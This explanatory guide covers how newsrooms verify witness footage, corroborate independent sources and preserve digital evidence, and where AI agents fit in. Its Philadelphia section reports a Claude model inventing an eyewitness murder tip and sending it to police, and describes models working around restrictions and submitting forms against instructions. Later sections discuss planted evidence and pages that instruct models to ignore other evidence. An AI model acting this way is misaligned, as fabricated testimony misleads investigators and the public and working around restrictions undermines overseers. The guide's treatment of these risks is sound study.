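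Browne's chapter recommends researching an account thoroughly before questioning its owner. The reporter checks where the owner seems to live, whether the videos come mostly from one place, and whether the account copies material from others. If the owner writes in a dialect, the narrator of the video should probably speak it too. The reporter also looks for the same person on other platforms. The reporter can then ask the owner some questions whose answers are already known. If the owner is dishonest about something the reporter can check, Browne advises being extra suspicious of the footage.

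The Tow Center's *Amateur Footage* found that Storyful verified the source, date and location of each video separately, and that the Associated Press also separated the uploader from the events shown. A convincing witness therefore could not make up for a doubtful date. An account in Nieman Reports explains that Storyful's staff chose the word "validation" over "verification" because some risk might always remain. It also argues that broadcasters should tell viewers what they did to check a video, rather than simply say they could not verify it.

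### Duties to the person contacted

Reporters should tell sources about their organisation and its intentions, as WITNESS's *Relevant Reporting* advises. WITNESS also reports that before contacting anyone about footage from Syria, Storyful's journalists asked who the uploader was, whom they supported, and whether they were an individual or a media activist group. It adds that the right wording can vary by country. In a civil war, a message that calls one side "rebels" or "terrorists" may end the conversation.

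Safety can be a reason to delay or avoid contact. A message from a foreign newsroom may appear on a locked phone while its owner is at a checkpoint or someone else is holding it. A reporter should not ask a witness to go back for a better shot. Bell prefers a phone call or private message to a public reply, partly because competitors can read the reply. A public reply is also visible to anyone who wants to find the witness.

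Consent to use a video does not cover publishing the source's name. Someone who has just escaped a fire may agree to things they later regret, so it is worth asking again when they are safe. If a source asks for confidentiality, the newsroom has to know where it stores the conversation and who can read it. Many AI agents run on another company's servers, so the text they process, including the source's name, is sent to that company.

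Even finding someone's contact details affects their privacy. Wardle observes that this research can make people feel more like stalkers than journalists, because a website mentioned on a YouTube profile can lead to its owner's home address and phone number. According to First Draft's *Verification 101*, a website-registration search played a major role in helping Storyful identify Dylann Roof, who attacked a church in Charleston. The same search can also identify a bystander who filmed a car crash.

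People accused in a story have a right of reply. Reporters normally tell them the specific allegations before publication and give them reasonable time to answer. This can conflict with finding out who they are. WITNESS points out that someone who uploads footage of their own side's abuses may not want to be identified and may delete the footage when a reporter writes to them. The newsroom should save a copy before making contact.

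GIJN's *A Guide to Verifying Digital Content in Emergencies* reprints the handbook's advice to have verification procedures in place before news breaks. That advice applies especially well to contacting witnesses, because deciding who may write to them is much easier when there is no breaking news.

### What an agent can prepare

Browne's checks on an account mostly involve reading and comparing, which agents do well. An agent can go through years of posts in several languages, list the places that appear in them and suggest how to reach the account's owner. It should stop searching once it finds one suitable way to make contact, instead of building a file on the person's family and workplace.

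The agent can also draft the questions in the source's language. Browne's chapter describes Google Translate translating the Syrian city names Lattakia and Daraa as "Protoplasm" and "Shield". Current models translate far better, but someone who knows the local politics should still read any message to a conflict zone.

Once the person replies, the agent can compare the answers with the file. Suppose a woman says she filmed a factory fire from her balcony at about 17:45, on a Samsung phone. The file gives a Samsung model and a time of 17:43 after conversion, but the camera was clearly at street level. The agent should report the mismatch without calling her a liar. She may have watched from the balcony and then gone downstairs to film, so the agent could suggest asking, "Did you move before you started filming?"

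An agent can audit a reporter's interview in the same way. Given the notes and the video, it can list the questions the reporter forgot to ask and mark claims in the draft article that come only from the witness.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 an AI agent invented an eyewitness account of a real unsolved murder and sent it to the police. Anthropic was testing its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it make up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to the Philadelphia police and had a tip form. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

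Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic, that the page contained no description of the perpetrator. The model also left the name and contact fields blank, so detectives could not have replied.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action by its models. It describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. That was partly luck in Philadelphia, where a model sent police a fake murder tip. A filter marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the centre that vets tips, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police did not explain why the filter caught it.

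Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. The company had a record of the tip all along. It had begun reviewing old test transcripts in July but reviewed its cybersecurity tests first and lower-risk ones like this last, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). An audit trail of outgoing messages does little to protect recipients unless someone reads it promptly.

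Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but not from submitting forms in general. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. That explanation fits the false tip poorly, because no instruction barred the model from sending it. A list of forbidden actions will always have gaps like this one, so it is safer to list the few actions an agent may take.

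An agent may fail to stop even when clearly told to. In another test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms without submitting them. According to Novaknown, Claude submitted several by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. A newsroom that wants an agent only to draft messages should therefore not give it access to an account that can send them.

Neither test involved journalism, so they cannot show how often a newsroom's agent would make such mistakes. The Philadelphia case does show that a model can write in the first person as a witness without anyone asking it to deceive. An agent trying to get a reluctant uploader to answer could plausibly pose as a neighbour or relative in the same way. A reporter who did that would have to answer to an editor, but a newsroom needs to decide in advance who is responsible when an agent does it.

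### Should an agent write first?

There is a good argument for letting an agent contact witnesses. After an earthquake, 200 people may post useful videos within an hour, in a language that nobody on duty speaks. Most fact-checking organisations are small, so without an agent, many of those people would probably get no message at all. The newsroom would then either ignore their videos or use them without asking. An agent can also send the same short, honest message every time, stating that it is an AI, which newsroom it works for and which editor will take over, whereas hurried reporters sometimes leave such details out.

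Even the first message to a source can cause harm. In Syria, Storyful's journalists had to judge which side an uploader supported before they wrote, and if an agent gets that wrong, the uploader suffers for it. An agent also repeats its mistake with everyone it contacts. Having an editor approve each message is slow for breaking news, but much faster than having the editor write them. An editor who spends 30 seconds on each of 200 drafts needs an hour and 40 minutes.

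Whether an agent should contact a source itself depends on the event. Browne's chapter mentions a woman in Florida who uploaded a video of lightning striking her backyard. An agent could reasonably send her a message that an editor had approved in advance. When the footage involves violence, a crime, a repressive government or a child, a person should choose whom to contact and approve each message.

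Interviewing is harder to delegate. Bell recommends phoning because, in his experience, people who are not genuine are more reluctant to talk directly. A text conversation with an agent loses that clue and gives an impostor time to prepare answers, perhaps with a chatbot's help. Voice agents can make phone calls, but many honest witnesses would hang up on a machine, so a refusal would reveal less. An agent may be more useful assisting the reporter. If the source agrees, it can listen to the call, check a map as the person describes the view, and suggest the next question.

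Before an agent interviews witnesses alone, a newsroom should test whether it can catch impostors, because a pleasant, fluent conversation is no evidence that the agent would notice a lie. The newsroom could have the agent and experienced reporters interview a mix of people who took a set of pictures and people who falsely claim they did, then compare how many false claimants the agent and the reporters catch.

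### Fabricated witnesses and organisations

The person answering the questions may also be fake. Schellmann and colleagues ask how a reporter can be confident of someone's identity over Zoom or the phone, and warn that a supposed expert could be an avatar or a bot. They also say that AI can cheaply produce a convincing copy of an organisation, with a working website, a plausible domain history and invented records.

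The Philadelphia tip was a crude example of a fabricated witness, and asking which description the witness meant would have exposed it. Someone who intended to deceive would prepare better answers, and could have a model produce them in a cloned voice.

The usual way to check an organisation is to call a number found somewhere other than its website or email, such as in an official register or a colleague's earlier correspondence. An agent can look for that number and record where it found it. If all the information it finds about the organisation originates from the organisation's own website, the agent should report that too.

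Some older tests of witnesses are now weaker. Wardle describes activists who held up that day's newspaper while filming. She did not consider this foolproof even then, and an AI image editor can now add the newspaper afterwards. Impostors once could not supply extra clips when asked, but a video generator can now make them from a single still. Asking for extra clips is still worthwhile because each one has to match the others, the real street and the position of the sun, which gives a forger more chances to make a mistake.

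On a video call, the reporter can ask the witness to point the camera out of the window they say they filmed from, and compare the view with a map. Live video can also be faked, so for an important story the newsroom should send a local reporter to meet the witness, if that is safe for both of them.

Witnesses also need to verify who is contacting them, since a message from a "reporter" may come from the police, a militia or a fraudster. Every message should therefore name a real editor whom the recipient can reach through the newsroom's public phone number. An agent should never write under an invented reporter's name. Some witnesses may prefer to come forward themselves, and Browne told the Reuters Institute that publishing his team's methods encourages people with more information to do so.

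## Corroboration by independent sources

Even a witness who answers every question convincingly may be mistaken, so many newsrooms require a reporter to find a second source before publishing a claim that rests on someone's word. Schellmann and colleagues list this two-source rule among the standards that newsrooms use to put their values into practice.

Two reports count as two sources only if neither derives from the other and they don't share an origin. Ten newspapers that print the same agency story give a reporter one source. An agent can easily miss this, because a search engine returns a list of pages without showing which page copied which.

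Two independent sources can both be wrong, especially if neither was in a position to know. Sometimes one source is enough, as when a court's own judgment shows what the court decided.

### What a copy adds

The difference between a copy and a second source is easiest to see in odds. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true before any reports come in, which is odds of 1 to 4. Then an outlet publishes a report of a kind that is five times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. To update, multiply the odds by five:

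1:4 × 5 = 5:4, and 5 ÷ (5 + 4) ≈ 56%

A second outlet with its own evidence, equally reliable, multiplies them by five again:

5:4 × 5 = 25:4, and 25 ÷ (25 + 4) ≈ 86%

If the second outlet only copied the first, it would have published the same text whether the claim was true or false, so its report leaves the probability at about 56%. Treating the copy as an independent source would overstate the probability by 30 percentage points.

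Many pairs of reports fall between these cases. Two reporters may interview different witnesses but take the death toll from the same police statement. If each report is right five times in six, which gives the same factor of five, and the correlation between their errors is *c*, two agreeing reports multiply the odds by (25 + 5*c*) ÷ (1 + 5*c*).

| Correlation between errors | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the claim is true |
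|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 25 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 10.6 | 73% |
| 0.6 | 7 | 64% |
| 1 (copy) | 5 | 56% |

Nobody can measure this correlation for two real news stories, so the numbers only show the pattern, which is that a second report loses most of its benefit well before it becomes a pure copy. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the same effect for three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time. Together, the three were worth 3.0 independent reports at a correlation of 0, 1.7 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and 1.0 at 1.

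They also tested the obvious remedy of telling a model to count each source once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly. But when the reports shared a source label and erred independently, their answers moved further from the correct probability because the instruction made them ignore real evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse in that case, but it did better when the reports were pure copies. An agent should therefore discount related reports according to how much they share, and ignore only the repeated part.

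### Finding a shared origin

Checkers look for shared origins in a few familiar places.

| Shared origin | Signs | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agency story | An agency credit, or identical sentences | Find the agency's version and see what the outlet added |
| One video clip | The same moment from the same camera position, perhaps cropped or mirrored | Trace the keyframes to the earliest upload |
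| Press release | The same figures and quotations | Search for a quotation and open the release |
| One unnamed official | Similar descriptions of the source, similar phrases, publication soon after a briefing | Ask each reporter whether they interviewed the official themselves |

Videos of an explosion filmed on two phones from different streets are independent recordings, even though they show the same event. If two broadcasters air one of those videos, they are both relying on the same recording.

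Independence is hardest to establish when the source is an unnamed official. If two newspapers each quote "a senior defence official", they could have spoken to two people or separately to the same person, and the text often doesn't show which. Reporters won't name the official to a competitor, but they may be willing to say whether they did their own interview.

Copying is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. They took a random sample of a larger collection, so they missed copies whose partners fell outside it. They then classified 150 of the matched pairs:

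- 52 were agency stories.
- 40 came from outlets with the same owner.
- 22 were syndicated, meaning that one outlet had licensed the material from another.
- 8 reproduced a press release, and one was an aggregator's republished article.
- 27 were false matches, which shared only text such as a login page.

Checking only for agency credits would therefore have missed more than half of the actual copies. The sample also predates easy AI rewriting, which can make a copy look like original reporting.

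### Judging an unfamiliar site

When a second report comes from an unfamiliar site, studying the site itself is a poor way to judge it, because the owner controls everything on it. Schellmann and colleagues note that people often rely on search rankings, social engagement and professional-looking design. Someone can use bots to fake the engagement and AI to fake the design.

Expert fact-checkers evaluate a web page by leaving it and reading what other sources say about it. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) cites research by Wineburg and McGrew on this habit, called lateral reading. A checker might search for the site's name while excluding its own pages, look up its owner, and see whether established outlets cite it or have caught it publishing false stories. These checks often take only a few minutes.

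An agent can do this for every site it cites. *Know Your Source*, from July 2026, offers a public collection of web documents covering 200 media outlets, for testing how well models write such background checks. These checks can also rely on sources that aren't independent. If five directories describe an institute as "a leading research centre" and all took the phrase from its "About" page, the agent has learned only what the institute says about itself.

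### RealTiCheck

The newest claims are the hardest to corroborate, because little reliable coverage exists yet. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, presented a system for them at the security conference CCS in November 2026. It is called RealTiCheck, and works roughly like this:

1. It searches the web for material about the claim.
2. It filters the results, keeping only mainstream news, only documents relevant to the claim, or only those that pass both tests.
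3. A language model judges whether each remaining piece of evidence supports the claim.
4. The system combines these judgements. If the share of supporting evidence reaches a set threshold, it labels the claim "supported", and otherwise "not supported".

The language model gets small, tightly defined tasks, and the facts come from the web.

On existing test collections RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. F1 combines two rates. Precision is the share of the system's "supported" labels that are right, and recall is the share of truly supported claims that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low:

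F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 60 of 100 claims are supported. A system labels 50 claims "supported", 45 of them correctly, and labels the other 50 "not supported". For the "supported" label, its precision is 90% and its recall is 75%, which gives an F1 of 0.82. For "not supported", its precision is 70% and its recall is 87.5%, which gives an F1 of 0.78. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.80, which is about what RealTiCheck scored.

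Removing irrelevant pages helped more than removing less established outlets. Using only relevant documents improved macro-F1 by 14.7%, compared with 5.9% for using only mainstream news. Applying both filters improved it by 19.1%.

Arya and colleagues then hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to check 174 claims, each less than 24 hours old, and compared their verdicts with RealTiCheck's. When the system required 75% of the evidence to support a claim, its precision on supported claims was 0.88. A 25% threshold gave the best balance of precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.83 on supported claims, rising to 0.87 where the fact-checkers all agreed. A newsroom could use a high threshold on ordinary days, when false positives are the main worry, and a low one during a crisis, when missing something matters more.

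Arya and colleagues were surprised that majority voting often did worse than a chosen threshold. Majority voting is a threshold fixed at 50%, which is probably too high for fresh news. Suppose a minister resigns this morning and the search finds ten relevant articles. Three report the resignation. The other seven are about the scandal behind it and were published yesterday, before the minister resigned. If the system counts those seven as not supporting the claim, a majority vote rejects a true claim that the 25% threshold accepts.

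### Counting articles

The percentage of articles supporting a claim measures independent evidence only if the system removes copies first. For example, eight of ten articles about a factory accident might reprint one agency story that blames a gas leak, while two local papers did their own reporting and quote engineers who rule a leak out. Support for the gas leak is then 80%, enough to pass even the 75% threshold. If the system counts the reprints as one source, one source supports the gas leak and two contradict it.

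A filter for mainstream news doesn't solve this, since mainstream outlets print a lot of agency copy.

Language models can make the same mistake without any explicit counting. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people, with either one report or three identical reprints under different outlets' names. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims with one report and 71% with three. Phi4 accepted 21% and 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% with one report, so the rate had little room to rise.

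Gemini 2.5 Pro handled identical text better, but it accepted every false claim when the three reports were worded differently. When a note said that three identical reports came from one wire story, it accepted no false claims, but it also rejected true ones. It therefore treated the note as a warning about the story rather than as a reason to count the three reports as one.

All four are small or older models. *LaunderBench* covers twelve, including some stronger ones. Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios in which five web pages repeat a claim about something fictional, such as the founding of a town called Veramoor in 1204. All five pages trace back to one weak source, in that case an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. Seven of the models presented the claim as established fact in 29% to 96% of scenarios. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) did so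 in 0% to 5%.

Some of those five may have responded only to the weak source's own admission. To test this, the researchers rewrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only two citation links, so that the pages led back to either one origin or two. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 of 100 cases with one origin and 93 of 100 with two. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 0 and 50. Claude Haiku 4.5's figures barely differed, at 68 and 75. Of the twelve models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus responded strongly to the links.

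A model can also detect weak or circular sourcing but fail to carry that finding into later steps. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it identified 97 of the 100 weak or circular cases. But when it answered only from a summary it had written, it presented 76 of the 100 claims as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced this to three. An agent that splits a check into several steps should therefore pass on an explicit statement, such as "five pages, one origin, origin unverified", rather than rely on a prose summary to preserve the doubt.

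### Networks of false sites

Most copying in ordinary journalism is innocent, but some publishers copy to make one source look like many. The best-known case is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, which a French government agency exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network has more than 190 websites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), it produces no original content and republishes material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources.

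Under the two-source rule, a thousand such articles add no corroboration to the original. They can still affect an agent because they appear in dozens of languages and under names that suggest local outlets. NewsGuard warned in its March 2025 audit, preserved in the AI Incident Database, that this makes the claims look more widespread to AI models.

Measurements of the effect disagree:

- In that audit, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives 33.55% of the time, refuted them 48.22% of the time and gave no answer in the rest, as the AI Incident Database records.
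- A later NewsGuard audit in 2025 tested false claims in the news more generally. Chatbots repeated them 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to the Ukrainian site Mezha. Claude did so 10% of the time and Perplexity 47%. NewsGuard blamed the rise on live web search, because chatbots that once declined to answer now used whatever they found.
- Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found in October 2025 that chatbots rarely cited Kremlin-linked sources and even more rarely agreed with the false claims.
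- In August 2026, reporters from NPR and researchers from NewsGuard put 30 questions to chatbots and search engines, based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives that had appeared since December 2025. The headline of NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) says the chatbots "did surprisingly well".

NewsGuard built its questions around known falsehoods, so its percentages measure how chatbots handle those falsehoods, not how often ordinary users receive propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues' audit was narrow. The NPR result is the most recent and suggests that chatbots have improved, at least on narratives that NewsGuard had already documented.

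Alyukov and colleagues blame most of the remaining problem on data voids, topics on which few reliable pages exist. If the only articles about an obscure official's supposed villa come from false sites, a search returns those. Deliberate seeding can also combine with data voids. Lawfare describes false stories that spread through fringe outlets until their particular phrases dominate search results for that topic. An agent should be wary when every report of a dramatic claim comes from outlets that nobody else cites.

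### Altered articles and late fact-checks

Planted evidence is most effective, on average, when it consists of real articles with key facts changed, such as a date, a dose or a name. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, found this by giving models 638 claims with three pieces of evidence each and replacing one, two or all three with planted material. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 chose the correct label out of six when given such altered articles. The RAFTS method first writes arguments for and against the claim.

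| Altered articles out of three | GPT-5.4 asked directly | GPT-5.4 with RAFTS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.2% | 51.7% |
| 1 | 38.7% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 33.2% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 18.2% | 9.1% |

The more elaborate method almost failed completely when just one of the three articles was altered, even though the other two were sound. It may have given the altered article too much weight by building a full argument from it. No method did best against every attack. In another attack, the planted pages contained instructions to ignore other evidence. With all three pages planted, STEEL, a method that assesses evidence in stages, still scored 42.8%, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.9% when asked directly.

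An agent can catch an altered article by comparing its decisive facts with the version on the publisher's own site. A forged institution is harder to catch because the forger controls the whole site. Schellmann and colleagues observe that journalists never defined an authoritative source very precisely, and that the category used to be stable because such sources were hard to fake. A news story and a research institute's web page may look like two sources when one person generated both. The agent should look for a reference to the institute that predates the claim and appears on a site the institute doesn't control.

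Reliable evidence may also appear only after an agent has answered. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues) is a benchmark for this situation, with sets of evidence that change over time. Even when the answer is online, agents don't always find or use it. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. Web search brought only moderate gains, while curated context raised macro-F1 by an average of 233%.

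Some deployed tools search only vetted sources. An agent that searches the open web should put a date and time on each verdict and repeat the search a day or a week later, at least for claims it marked "not enough information".

### Grouping reports by origin

Metales and colleagues' method suggests how an agent could group reports before weighing them:

1. Remove standard text, such as login notices, that appears in many unrelated articles.
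2. Split each article into overlapping runs of five words. For each pair of articles, divide the number of runs they share by the number of different runs in both together. Link the pair if the result is at least 0.6.
3. For other reports that resemble each other in topic, list the names, places, dates and numbers in the later one. Link the two if less than 40% of that list is new.
4. Join linked articles into groups.
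5. Keep the earliest report in each group and show only those reports to the model that judges the claim.

The five-word comparison is sensitive to rewording. "The mayor resigned on Monday after the audit" contains four runs of five words. Changing "after" to "following" leaves only one intact, so the two versions share one of seven distinct runs and score 1 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.14, far below the limit. In a long article, one changed word lowers the score much less, and the method found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that three language models had rewritten.

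Step 3 is meant to catch rewrites. If eight of the ten names and numbers in a later report also appear in the earlier one, only 20% are new, and the agent treats the later report as a copy. A reporter who did their own interviews would normally add another witness or figure. This test caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on which model wrote them, and wrongly linked one of 100 pairs of independent reports. It caught 74% when the rewriting model also invented a few details.

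The method does much worse with ordinary journalism. Reporters who rework a press release usually add facts of their own, and the test recognised only 11 of 63 such pairs (17%). It can also link two reports that contain the same names but contradict each other, for example if a minister confirmed something in one and denied it in the other.

Grouping still helped a good deal. The researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and ran the method on them. With all reports visible, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims, depending on the kind of copy. With one report per group, it accepted 9% of those spread by plain copies, 14% of those spread by rewrites and 34% of those spread by rewrites with invented details. Grouping also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

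An agent shouldn't accept a claim just because two groups of reports support it. If the method for detecting copies finds each one with a probability of 92%, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%, and a missed copy looks like a second source. More copies make a miss more likely. Requiring two groups would also reject every true claim that only one outlet has reported so far.

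Explicit evidence can improve the grouping. Jiao and colleagues suggest using links and quotations to detect copying between sources, and publication dates to establish who copied whom. They add that any of these signals can be absent or wrong, so the resulting map of sources is an estimate.

The agent should also keep the rest of each group in its records, because a copy may contain an extra detail. Medical reviewers already do this when several papers describe one clinical trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that, under the Cochrane Handbook, reviewers should link the papers and keep the useful information from each.

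Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a commercial checker that starts at even odds, multiplies them for each piece of evidence, and counts evidence with a shared origin only once. Their published test gave the system a single text for each claim, with web search and source weighing switched off, so it did not measure how well the count-once rule works.

GauntletScore also requires two AI models to find a contradiction in the text before accepting it. This can catch misreadings, but two models reading the same article still rely on one source. Similarly, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents may add much less information than three independent ones would if they share a model family, a search collection or a tool.

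### Judgements about independence that need a person

An agent should group articles by their original source, because nobody can compare hundreds of them by hand on deadline. It can also check a reporter's draft. If the draft cites two newspapers for a casualty figure, the agent can look for an agency story or press release that both relied on.

The agent should hand the case to a person when the text alone can't show whether the sources are independent. Someone has to phone the two reporters who quoted an unnamed official. Someone who knows the people involved has to judge whether two witnesses agreed on their story beforehand, or whether two rival militias have a common reason to blame a third. Metales and colleagues call this kind of coordination an open problem for their method, because the sources don't copy each other and so leave no shared text to find.

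An editor also decides how much independence a story needs. A single agency report may be enough for a football result, while an accusation of murder may need more than two sources. To make that decision, the editor needs to see the groups of related articles, the link or shared passage that connects each group, and the earliest report in it. A summary such as "14 articles, 12 of them from one agency story, plus two local reports that quote different witnesses" is more useful than "confirmed by 14 sources", which leaves out how the articles are related.

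## Preserving evidence and recording its chain of custody

An author or platform may remove a post within hours of a checker finding it. Graphic footage is among the material most likely to disappear, and it is often the best evidence of a crime. Investigators therefore save material before they analyse it, usually before they know whether it is genuine.

If a video is used in court years after an investigator found it, the other side may ask whether it is still the same video. To show that it is, the investigator needs a chain of custody, which is a dated record of who held an item and what they did to it. Software can keep most of this record, so an AI agent is well suited to the work, but it can also spoil the evidence by handling it carelessly.

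### The six phases of the Berkeley Protocol

The main international guide is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center, 2020). The UN human rights office and the university's researchers wrote it for people investigating human rights abuses and international crimes. It sets out principles instead of recommending particular software, and divides an investigation into six phases:

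1. Online inquiry. Investigators search for new material or monitor known accounts. They write down their research question, assumptions and keywords, and the route that led to each relevant item. They need not record every search result.
2. Preliminary assessment. They decide whether to collect an item. They consider whether it is relevant, looks reliable at first sight, is likely to vanish and is safe to download, and what legal duties come with holding it.
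3. Collection. They copy the item from the internet.
4. Preservation. They store it so that it stays unaltered, findable and readable for years.
5. Verification. They examine the source, the file and the content, and see whether the three are consistent.
6. Investigative analysis. They interpret the material, draw conclusions and look for gaps, which may start another round of searching.

Investigators usually preserve material before verifying it, so a good archive will contain some material that later proves false. If a video seems likely to disappear, they save the most reliable version they have and keep looking for a better one.

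Every extra file may show a victim's face or a bystander's home, and whoever holds it has to protect it. This is a reason to keep the second phase when software does the collecting, even though people are tempted to skip it because saving everything is easy.

### What to record at collection

A screenshot is enough for internal notes. For anything that might become evidence, the Berkeley Protocol lists eight things to capture. It treats the first three as the minimum for use in court, although requirements vary between courts.

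| What to record | What it can show later |
|---|---|
| Web address | Where the item was |
| The page's HTML source code | Details that the visible page leaves out |
| Full-page capture with date and time | What a visitor saw |
| Embedded media files | The video or image itself, as the platform supplied it |
| Embedded metadata | The uploader's ID, the upload time and any location tag |
| Context, such as comments and the account's biography | How others reacted, for example a reply saying the video is old |
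| Collection data | Who captured the item and when, from which IP address and under which account |
| Hash value | Whether the file has changed since |

The collection data can put the investigator at risk, since it may reveal their name, their internet address and any false identity they used to view the page. Reports should therefore keep these details separate from the findings that the parties must disclose.

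Investigators then leave one copy untouched, the evidentiary copy, and do all their cropping and brightening on working copies, preferably in separate storage.

### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same digest, but even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

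The chance that two different files share a SHA-256 digest by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Researchers have constructed pairs of different files that share a digest under the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so investigators should use a function that experts currently accept.

A matching digest shows that a file has not changed since someone first hashed it. Suppose a witness films an explosion and sends the video to a reporter through a messaging app. The app compresses the video, so the reporter receives a different file from the one on the witness's phone. If the reporter hashes the received file on arrival, a matching digest a year later shows that the newsroom still has that same file. It doesn't show who filmed the explosion or whether the witness cut ten seconds from the video before sending it.

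If the witness later hands over the original, its digest will not match the reporter's, even though both files show the same explosion. The mismatch does not indicate forgery. The reporter should hash the original too, note that the app produced the first version, and compare the two frame by frame. Platforms also convert uploaded videos, so two investigators who download the same post at different resolutions will get different digests.

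An invented log for a video from social media might look like this, with shortened digests:

| Time (UTC) | Who | Action | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Dec, 09:12 | Reporter | Downloaded the video and stored the evidentiary copy | 7c1e… |
| 4 Dec, 09:40 | Agent | Made a working copy | 7c1e… |
| 4 Dec, 09:52 | Agent | Brightened the working copy and saved it as a new file | b40a… |
| 5 Dec, 08:00 | Archive software | Hashed the evidentiary copy again | 7c1e… |

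The third digest differs because the agent brightened the picture, and the log records the change. Without that entry, a lawyer who found the altered file would have good reason to be suspicious.

Someone who can replace a stored file may also be able to replace its digest in the log. A trusted timestamp makes this harder. An outside service, which doesn't need the file itself, signs the digest together with the time, and the signature proves that the file existed by then.

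Files also decay, so the Berkeley Protocol passes on the usual advice to keep three copies on two types of storage, with one copy in a different place. It suggests regularly checking the hashes of random samples, but if 10 of 10,000 files are damaged, a random check of 500 has only about a 40% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Software can hash all 10,000 overnight instead of sampling them.

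### Archiving tools in use

Bellingcat's *Auto Archiver* is a free program that does much of this automatically. The user gives it a list of web addresses, for example in a Google Sheet. It saves the posts, videos, images or pages on a local disk or in cloud storage, then writes the result of each attempt in the sheet. Bellingcat first used it internally for the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and released it in 2022. By August 2025 it had preserved more than 150,000 pages and posts, according to Bellingcat's article *The Open Source Tool That Has Preserved 150,000 Pieces of Online Evidence*, reposted by beSpacific. Large newsrooms and NGOs also use it.

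The Auto Archiver saves the pages an investigator has chosen. Hunchly, a commercial program, also records how the investigator reached those pages by saving every page they view. Bellingcat's staff use Hunchly so that another researcher or a prosecutor can later follow the whole process, as the Reuters Institute's *How Bellingcat collects, verifies and archives digital evidence of war crimes* explains.

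Archivists can store captured pages in the WACZ format. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Web Archives* explains that each file includes a list of hashes for everything in it, so any later change to an image or a line of text produces a mismatch. An optional digital signature identifies who made the archive and when. Without it, a forger could change a page and recompute the list.

Mnemonic, a non-profit in Berlin, preserves footage on a much larger scale. It grew out of the Syrian Archive, founded in 2014, and also runs archives for Yemen, Sudan and Ukraine. In 2020 the Syrian Archive and two other groups filed a criminal complaint with German prosecutors over the sarin attacks on Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun. The complaint came seven years after the Ghouta attack, long enough for many of the original posts to disappear.

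### Open-source material in court

The International Criminal Court has its own technical standard for digital evidence. The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* notes that each item must come with a chronological chain of custody and the identity of its source.

In August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of murdering 33 people. The evidence included videos of killings that had circulated on social media. Al-Werfalli died in 2021 before he could be tried, so the case shows that such footage can support a warrant, but not whether it would have withstood a defence lawyer's challenge.

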